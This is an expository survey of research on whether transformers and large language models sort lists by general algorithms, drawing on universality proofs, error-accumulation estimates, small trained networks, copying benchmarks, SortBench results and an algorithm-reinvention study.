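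In 2019 Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) gave a proof for GPT-style transformers that write one token for each step of the machine. In both constructions, each token records what the machine wrote and how its head moved. The network combines the moves to find the head's current position on the tape, then attends to the most recent token that records a write at that position to find the symbol there.

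Attention averages the moves instead of adding them, so the network has to distinguish smaller and smaller differences as the log grows. The 2019 proof assumes unlimited precision, while Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits grows logarithmically with the text's length. Real models have fixed precision and a limited window, so they could follow such a construction only up to some length.

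*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) avoids the assumption about precision by proving the result for a specific model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. The proof uses a lag system, a list of rules for extending a string of symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the string's first two symbols, appends the one or two symbols that rule gives, and deletes the first symbol. The paper's lag system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, and it simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

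The researchers put all the rules into a prompt and used an automated search to find a wording that made the model apply every rule correctly. At each step the model receives only this prompt and two symbols, and it always picks the most probable token. Checking 1,857 cases is therefore enough to prove that it will always apply the rules correctly, however long the computation runs.

The proof still requires unlimited memory, which the model itself does not have. Other software stores the growing string, feeds the front of it to the model and adds the model's output to the end. The model must also sometimes write two symbols for each one deleted, because otherwise the string could not grow and the system could use only as much memory as the input takes up.

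Lewandowski and colleagues then proved the same for networks with random weights. They trained an encoder and a decoder to translate the 249 symbols into and out of vectors that an untrained network processed correctly. This worked for all 30 sets of random weights in each of three network types once the vectors had 64 entries.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model's ability to compute easier to reach through ordinary language, but does not create that ability. They attribute a language model's failures at reasoning tasks to not finding the right prompt, rather than to an inherent limit. The universality result supports this only in a weak sense, because in the Llama experiment the prompt contains all the rules and the model just looks them up. A Python dictionary with 1,857 entries would work equally well inside the same loop.

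This small table is only one part of an algorithm, as in the hand-built sorting networks. The other parts here are the loop and the memory. A small table of steps is enough to run any program, so universality is an easy standard to meet.

Like the universal approximation theorems, these results are existence proofs. They show that there are weights or prompts that make a transformer run a given program, but not that training on sorted lists, or even on sorts with the steps written out, will produce such weights, or that a model will run a sorting program when a user asks it to sort.

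### What a single pass cannot do

The common explanation for the value of written steps, that a single pass cannot solve certain problems, is only partly proved. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. A single pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Nearly all complexity theorists think that TC<sup>0</sup> is much smaller than P, but nobody has proved that the two differ.

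The stronger assumption behind the example of the cups, that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, was also still unproved in August 2026. The best-known AI proofs of the following months do not settle it. The proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the field's most important result of the year, concerns circuits that add and multiply, not the gates that define TC<sup>0</sup>. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that P versus NP was still open in early December. Resolving it would determine whether a model could solve many hard search problems with a manageable number of written steps.

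A model that can write unlimited steps can certainly solve more problems than it can in a single pass. A computer can reproduce a single pass with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and computers with more memory can provably solve more problems. But a single pass is already enough for sorting, so if written steps help a model sort, it must be because they make the task easier to learn or to carry out reliably.

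### How errors add up

Suppose a model sorts 100 different numbers by writing out comparisons, and each comparison has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. Bubble sort, which sweeps through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order, makes 4,950 comparisons. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999<sup>4,950</sup>, or about 0.7%. Merge sort makes at most 573 comparisons, so the chance that all of them are right is at least 56%.

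| Method | Steps | Chance that all are right at 99.9% per step | Accuracy per step needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 4,950 comparisons | 0.7% | 99.998% |
| Merge sort | up to 573 comparisons | 56% | 99.98% |
| Writing the sorted list directly | 100 numbers | 90% | 99.9% |

Two algorithms that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in reliability when an imperfect model runs them. The last row also shows that writing more steps can make a model less reliable. Extra steps help only if comparing two numbers is easier for the model than finding the next number among 100, by enough to offset the added chances for error.

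The 0.7% figure understates bubble sort's chance of success, because bubble sort can repair some errors. If it wrongly leaves 2, 1, 3 unchanged at the first comparison, it compares 2 and 1 again in its last comparison and swaps them. Merge sort cannot repair a merge that puts two numbers in the wrong order, because every later merge keeps them in that order.

Errors may not be independent, either. If a model makes random mistakes, it can make each comparison three times and take the majority answer, which would raise bubble sort's success rate from 0.7% to 98.5%. But if a model always puts 41 and 42 in the wrong order, repeating the comparison doesn't help. The model would fail on every list that contains both numbers, with either algorithm, because no other comparison can determine their order.

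### Networks trained to carry out the steps

Experiments with step-by-step sorting differ in how much of the procedure the network has to supply. An early example came in 2020, when Yan and colleagues introduced neural execution engines, transformers that learn the subroutines of an algorithm. To run selection sort, the network finds the smallest remaining number and updates a mask that hides the numbers already used. A loop outside the network feeds the mask back in. Ordinary transformers became inaccurate on longer lists as their attention spread out, but the networks with masks stayed nearly perfect on lists far longer than those in training. However, Yan and colleagues had divided the task into subroutines themselves, so the networks did not have to discover selection sort.

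A network can also learn to sort by swaps without any examples. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (2025), Bhalla, Fan and colleagues trained 475 small transformers to sort the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards. At each step the network chose two adjacent numbers, other software swapped them, and the network received the new list. The reward was 1 for a swap that put the list in order and −0.001 for any other swap.

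The researchers tested each network on every possible ordering and counted how often its swap brought the list closer to sorted order. Among networks whose vectors had more than 16 entries, 99.2% of those for six numbers chose correctly every time, but only 37.4% of those for eight numbers did. For eight numbers, longer training raised average accuracy from 74.3% after 2 million steps to 90.7% after 10 million.

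Most of the accurate networks seemed to use the same method. Their attention scores roughly followed the size of the numbers, although the networks received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols. In networks with sufficiently long vectors, the scores put about 87% of pairs in the right order for six numbers and 78% for eight, where chance would give 50%. The networks then tended to swap the neighbouring pair with the largest drop in score from left to right. For 3, 1, 2, this rule gives the same two swaps as the table above, but it isn't bubble sort because it doesn't sweep through the list from one end.

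This description is incomplete. The swap it predicted matched the network's choice about 76% of the time, and one of its top two predictions matched more than 92% of the time. Bhalla and colleagues did not alter the attention scores to see whether the choice changed. Six numbers have only 720 orderings, so training could have covered them all. Each network also worked at only one length. Accuracy stopped improving once the vectors had about six entries, but the attention scores kept following the order of the numbers more closely up to about 30 entries. The test score did not reveal this internal difference, as with the two kinds of sorting network that Gatmiry and colleagues found.

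Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the weaker networks got stuck because they swapped the most obviously wrong neighbours, when sorting sometimes requires making the list temporarily worse. This can't be right for swaps of neighbours, because swapping two neighbours that are out of order always reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by one, so repeating it always sorts the list. The cause of those failures is still unclear.

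At the other extreme, researchers can supply the whole algorithm. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* describes a version of Llama 3.2 with a simulated computer attached to its final layer. The computer contained a ready-made insertion sort of 42 instructions, which training could not change. When asked to sort a string such as "cadb", the language model only had to learn to choose this program and pass it the right letters. During training, it was shown the correct answers but not the correct inputs for the program.

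The model's accuracy was 36.5% on strings of eight characters, 35.0% on ten and 33.4% on twelve. The paper attributes the errors mainly to difficulty reading the input, because one token can contain several letters. Training was also difficult because a sort often takes hundreds of instructions, and gradient descent has to trace the error back through each of them. The same design worked perfectly with a simple calculator in place of the sorting program. A model that contains a correct sorting algorithm can therefore still fail to sort if the rest of the network gives the algorithm the wrong list.

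### When the parts work but the whole does not

The model in the remaining experiment had to carry out every step in text. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) taught a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They first trained it on the parts of the procedure: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit from a number, and attaching digits to the left of the result. They then trained it on 1,800 complete multiplications with every step written out.

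After learning the parts, the model was 99.8% accurate at the multiplications and additions, 99.0% at extracting digits and 99.5% at attaching them. But after the final stage it completed only 42.1% of 200 new multiplications correctly. A model trained directly on the full task got 13.5% right.

Accumulated errors in the individual operations explain little of this failure. A five-digit number needs about 20 of these operations, four for each digit. If errors were independent and as rare as in the separate tests, all 20 would succeed about 91% of the time. A score of 42% would mean that each operation was only about 96% accurate. The model may have become worse at the operations in the last stage of training, or it may have lost track of the carry or of its place in the procedure. It often stopped before finishing, so a program asked it to continue, up to ten times.

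The calculation above for 100 numbers has the same weakness, because it counts only comparisons. A model that sorts in text also has to copy the list, track which pair comes next and detect when it has finished. Its accuracy on isolated comparisons could therefore greatly overstate its chance of sorting a list.

### Does following a procedure count as learning it?

Ben Slama and Armetta begin with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding them. They see a similar limit in language models, which apply rules without grasping what the symbols mean. But running an algorithm doesn't require understanding. A Turing machine understands nothing, and a clerk can carry out merge sort from a sheet of instructions without knowing what it is for, so a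 model can run a sorting algorithm even if Searle is right.

A more relevant objection is that a model trained on written-out sorts has only copied a procedure that people devised. This matters if the question is whether training can discover an algorithm. The 2016 survey of forecasts made the same distinction by ruling out help with the form of the solution. By that standard, the networks that Bhalla and colleagues trained with rewards come closer to discovering an algorithm than the multiplication model does. But a model can learn a procedure without discovering it, just as most people learn long multiplication from a teacher.

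It also matters whether the procedure is stored in the prompt or in the weights. Llama 4 could run the lag system only while the 1,857 rules were in its prompt. Its weights contained a general ability to look up and apply rules, but not that program. If a model is given only a list and writes out a merge sort, the procedure must come from its weights.

Even then, the model may not use the written steps to produce its answer. A transformer can sort a short list without them, so it could write plausible swaps and still take the final answer directly from the input. Editing the text can distinguish these cases. If someone changes the line 1, 3, 2 to 1, 4, 2 and lets the model continue, it will write 1, 2, 4 if it works from its latest line, or 1, 2, 3 if it goes back to the original list. This is the same kind of test as tampering with a comparison inside a network, but it requires no access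 to the weights.

A model that passes this test might still have learned the procedure only for lists of the lengths it saw in training. Ben Slama and Armetta tested their model only on numbers with four to six digits, the same range as in its training examples. Their results show that it learned to carry out the procedure some of the time, but not whether it could do so for seven-digit numbers.

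## How general-purpose language models sort

The neural networks whose sorting researchers have studied internally are small, and most were trained only to sort. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5 learned from many kinds of text, and sorted lists were a tiny part of it. To sort a list, it also has to follow the instruction, read items that may span several tokens, and copy each item exactly. Any of these steps can fail, so its wrong answers are weaker evidence of how it sorts than those of a small network trained only to sort.

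### Copying long lists

Leading models make mistakes even when they only have to copy a list. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models to turn a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list without changing the values or their order. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on a substantial share of the lists, although every list fitted easily into their context windows. In this and a second copying task, accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. Models released since then may do better.

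The inputs were deliberately difficult, since many of the lists came from waves that repeat the same values. In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the text was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the text less accurately the more repetition remained.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found the same contrast with letters. The models they tested copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of a single letter. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical letters, it wrote too many in one trial, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third.

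A model can copy a text in two obvious ways. It can keep track of its position and look up the token at the same position in the original. Or it can search the original for the last few tokens it wrote and copy the token that follows them. The second method works on random text but fails when the same few tokens occur in many places. Wen and colleagues think that large models use a mixture of the two. They found such a mixture in a small transformer but did not examine the internals of the large models. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by position, so the architecture does not make token matching necessary.

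Guo and colleagues explain why stopping is hard. After enough identical tokens, a network with limited precision can fail to register one more, just as adding 1 to 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 16,777,216 again. Beyond that point, the network makes the same prediction however many copies it has written, so it cannot stop at the right one. Their proof does not cover rotary encodings, the type of positional encoding in most current models. But in their experiments, small transformers with rotary encodings had similar trouble. Near the longest training length of 2,000 letters, they correctly copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings made of one letter.

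If a list contains 300 nines, a model sorting it has to write exactly 300 nines. A model that sorts distinct numbers by successor search avoids this problem.

Models also miscopy ordinary text. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced passages from contracts exactly only 56% of the time. Extra training and a decoding method designed for copying raised the rate for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 16% to 96%.

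Recent tests of sorting itself are harder to find. *SEPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, includes one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With the improved prompt, the model correctly sorted 79% of lists of up to five words, 70% of lists of six to ten words, and 31% of lists of 16 or more. A constant 5% chance of error per word would give similar results: 77% for five words, 66% for eight, and 36% for twenty. *SEPO* attributes the decline to errors that add up over the list, and argues that instructions such as "copy the words exactly" cannot replace an algorithm. But a model that had an algorithm and carried out each step imperfectly would show the same pattern.

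Accuracy also declines on tasks that involve no comparisons. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli asked three language models to reverse lists of increasing length. A formula that assumes small errors accumulate in the attention mechanism matched the results well, although it overestimated one model's accuracy on short lists. Some of the mistakes models make when sorting long lists may therefore have nothing to do with sorting.

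### SortBench

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), the most detailed test of sorting, gave seven models 1,440 lists and asked for only the sorted list in reply. It separates mistakes in the order from mistakes in the items. The models are now long out of date, but the benchmark is still useful for seeing what goes wrong.

SortBench has 18 types of list. The basic ones contain whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, decimals in the same range, or English words. The advanced ones include negative numbers, decimals below 0.0001, random letters, words with the same three letters added to the front, and number words such as "three". Six control types contain lists that are already sorted or lists in which every item appears twice. The lengths double from 2 to 256, with ten lists of each type at each length.

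The order score depends on U<sub>P</sub>, the share of all pairs in the output that are in the wrong order, and U<sub>N</sub>, the share of neighbouring pairs that are:

order score = 1 − (U<sub>P</sub> + U<sub>N</sub>)/2

The item score depends on I<sub>+</sub> and I<sub>−</sub>, the numbers of added and missing items divided by the length of the original list:

item score = 1 − (I<sub>+</sub> + I<sub>−</sub>)/2

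For the list 31, 7, 58, 12, some possible outputs would score as follows:

| Output | Order score | Item score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 31, 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 31, 12, 58 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 7, 12, 58 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last output, which a "stochastic parrot" might write, still gets half the points. The total score is the average of the first two scores multiplied by a third score for valid formatting. Longer lists count for more, so the lists of 256 items determine half of a model's result.

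| Model | Total | Order | Items | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

These figures give partial credit, so they don't show how many lists a model sorted perfectly. A model that left one item out of every 256-item list would score 0.999, but it would fail every time by Bayless's standard. The order and item scores are also hard to compare with each other, because the right items in random order score about 0.5 for order, while a list of only wrong items scores 0 for items.

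All the models dropped or added items in long lists. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this seems to have had little to do with sorting, since its item score was 0.912 on the basic lists and 0.913 on the control lists, half of which were already in order. It reliably preserved whole numbers but not words or decimals. The other models also tended to have more trouble with items that take several tokens, which fits the idea that the errors came from copying. Sorting seems to have mattered more for GPT-4o, whose item score rose from 0.955 on the basic lists to 0.998 on the control lists.

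The best and worst models both reason in writing before they answer. o3-mini came first, but it often failed on number words. The alphabetical order of "two, one, three" is "one, three, two", but o3-mini tended to convert the words to numbers and return 1, 2, 3. This output was in order but contained none of the original items. Models without written reasoning did not make this mistake.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote so much that it strayed from the task. For example, it compared words letter by letter and then explained how sorting works, or looked for a formula behind a list of random numbers. In other cases, it repeatedly copied the whole list to check it and lost items.

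o3-mini often did well without writing out a sort. Herbold gave it one 256-item list of each type in ChatGPT, which displays a summary of the reasoning. For about half the types, the summary contained only a restatement of the task, and in all those cases the list came out correctly sorted. A summary can leave things out, but it looks as if the model produced these lists directly, with the weights doing the sorting.

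GPT-4o cannot have memorized the lists, because there are more than 10<sup>240</sup> ways to choose 256 different whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. It had an order score of 0.986 on the basic lists without writing any reasoning, so it must use some rule that works across lists. These results don't show what the rule is, or whether it is a correct sorting algorithm.

### Memory and partial rules

Some ordered lists are common in text, so a model can recall them without sorting. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on putting US presidents in chronological order. As the lists grew, the model's order at first matched the true one less closely, then improved as the lists approached the complete list of presidents, although perfect answers became much rarer. In 64 trials, the model added presidents who were not in the prompt. The paper suggests that the model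 sometimes fell back on the full list it had learned in training.

GPT-4.1 was also more accurate on the well-known presidents of the 18th century than on those of the 19th. This fits a 2023 finding by McCoy and colleagues that a language model's accuracy depends on how common the task and the correct answer are in text. But a model that hasn't learned when a president served would misplace that president even with a perfect sorting algorithm. Lists of numbers are a cleaner test because the prompt contains all the information needed to sort them.

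Studies of how large models calculate give a stronger reason to doubt that they use a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. One rule might apply when a number falls in a certain range, another when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No rule works for every sum, but in combination they often produce the right answer.

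Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found something similar when models compare two quantities. Comparing two items is the basic step of many sorting algorithms. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the quantities were close.

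A correct method would convert both quantities to the same unit and then compare them. A cruder method would only weigh which number is larger against which unit is larger. It would give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer.

Sasaki and colleagues tested how well each method predicted a model's preferences. In one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the true ratio of the two lengths explained 69% of the variation across all pairs, but only 2% among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. The number and unit differences together explained 82% across all pairs and 76% among the close ones. When the researchers altered the models' internal states, changing the parts associated with the number and unit differences shifted the answers more effectively than changing the parts associated with the converted quantities.

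Suppose a model compared lengths only by which number is larger and which unit is larger, and gave more weight to the unit. It would judge 300 cm shorter than 1.2 m, and a merge sort from shortest to longest that used this comparison would always put 300 cm before 1.2 m. The procedure would still be merge sort, but the order would be wrong. So evidence that a model uses heuristics in one step doesn't rule out that it runs an algorithm in the rest.

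The study is also only indirect evidence about how models sort plain numbers, which have no units to combine. The small sorting networks are a closer parallel. They search by a general rule but use a learned table of scores that is unreliable for some gaps. Large models might likewise combine a general search with comparisons that are only approximately right, though nobody has shown this for sorting.

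### Evidence for general procedures

Copying has the clearest general mechanism in large models. Guo and colleagues tested random strings of up to 3,000 letters, which no model can have seen, so copying them requires a procedure that doesn't depend on the content. The failures on repeated text support this, because they occur where matching recent tokens would go wrong, not where the text is unfamiliar.

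*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a language model that learned an explicit sorting algorithm. The researchers gave the model actions for comparing and swapping items and trained it by reinforcement learning. After about 70 training steps, it sorted every list of four numbers correctly. If the model always takes its most probable action, its choices form a fixed decision tree, in which the result of each comparison determines what it does next. The researchers removed a few redundant comparisons from this tree and wrote it down as an algorithm.

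But four numbers have only 24 possible orders, so a tree can have a separate branch for each. The model still made some mistakes with five numbers, whereas a method such as insertion sort works on lists of any length. The model was also trained to sort with these actions, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary language model sorts a list in one go.

Eberle and colleagues called in 2025 for systematic research into which algorithms language models use. For sorting, researchers have mostly done this work on small networks, where they could extract a five-line program. Which algorithms large models use to sort remains an open question.

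### Writing the program instead

A model that can run code doesn't have to rely on its own sorting. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) shows that running code helps with addition. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell significantly below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

A language model that writes a sorting program may only be remembering one. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget classic algorithms, then tested whether the models could work them out again. The 20 algorithms they chose include Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths and Euclid's for finding common divisors, but no sorting algorithms.

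For each algorithm, they first trained a model on examples of refusing to explain it. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge, to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. After this, 90% to 96% of the answers to test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm.

The model then had to solve a programming problem within a time limit that allowed for the forgotten algorithm but ruled out much slower methods. An equivalent test for merge sort might require a program that sorts a million numbers without calling a built-in sorting routine. Merge sort needs at most about 20 million comparisons for this, while selection sort needs about 500 billion. The model could run Python, and when a solution failed, a copy of the same model offered feedback. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help:

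| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. The models did best on simple algorithms. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of attempts but never recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without a hint. With a step-by-step hint, it recovered Strassen's method in 88% of attempts too, so the difficulty was in finding the idea rather than writing the code.

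In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing their weights. This lowered the average success rate of four models by 23 percentage points. A model that worked out each solution from scratch would not need the name, so these models probably use it to recall the algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after forgetting as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of the algorithm probably survives. But the training that makes the models forget can also damage them and make the rates too low. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to an average of 68%. The models trained this way are also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models. Zhao and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a system based on language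 models that has found algorithms better than the best human ones for some tasks.

### The sorting milestone from 2016

The forgetting experiment is relevant to a dispute over whether a model that had seen quicksort in training could meet the Python milestone in the 2016 survey. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore supported the lenient reading, that it could, by pointing to the StarCraft milestone, which described a player "given a video of the screen" and presumably did not limit what the player could learn from beforehand. A model that had truly forgotten quicksort and then reinvented it would meet the Python milestone on the strict reading too.

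To meet the milestone, a system had to sort lists much larger than those in its training without being given the form of the solution. According to the survey question, one earlier type of network had sorted larger lists, but only by training on step-by-step records that revealed much of the method. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within three years, a 50% chance within five and a 90% chance within ten, or by 2026.

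Researchers were still forecasting the milestone after Levermore counted it as met in March 2023. That autumn, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated all 32 questions from 2016 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whether or not AI had already reached the milestones. A commenter on Levermore's analysis had complained that respondents to the 2022 survey put several milestones about five years away even though AI had clearly reached at least one of them.

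A general-purpose language model is a poor candidate for this milestone, however well it sorts. Its training text includes explanations and implementations of sorting algorithms, so it has had a lot of help with the form of the solution. For most leading models, outsiders also can't check how long the sorted lists in that text were.

The two-stage networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained fit the wording better, since they had no information about the method and generalized from lists of 16 numbers to lists of 256. Whether 256 counts as "much larger" than 16 is debatable. They also can't sort much longer lists, because their vocabulary has only 256 numbers and they never learned to handle repeats.
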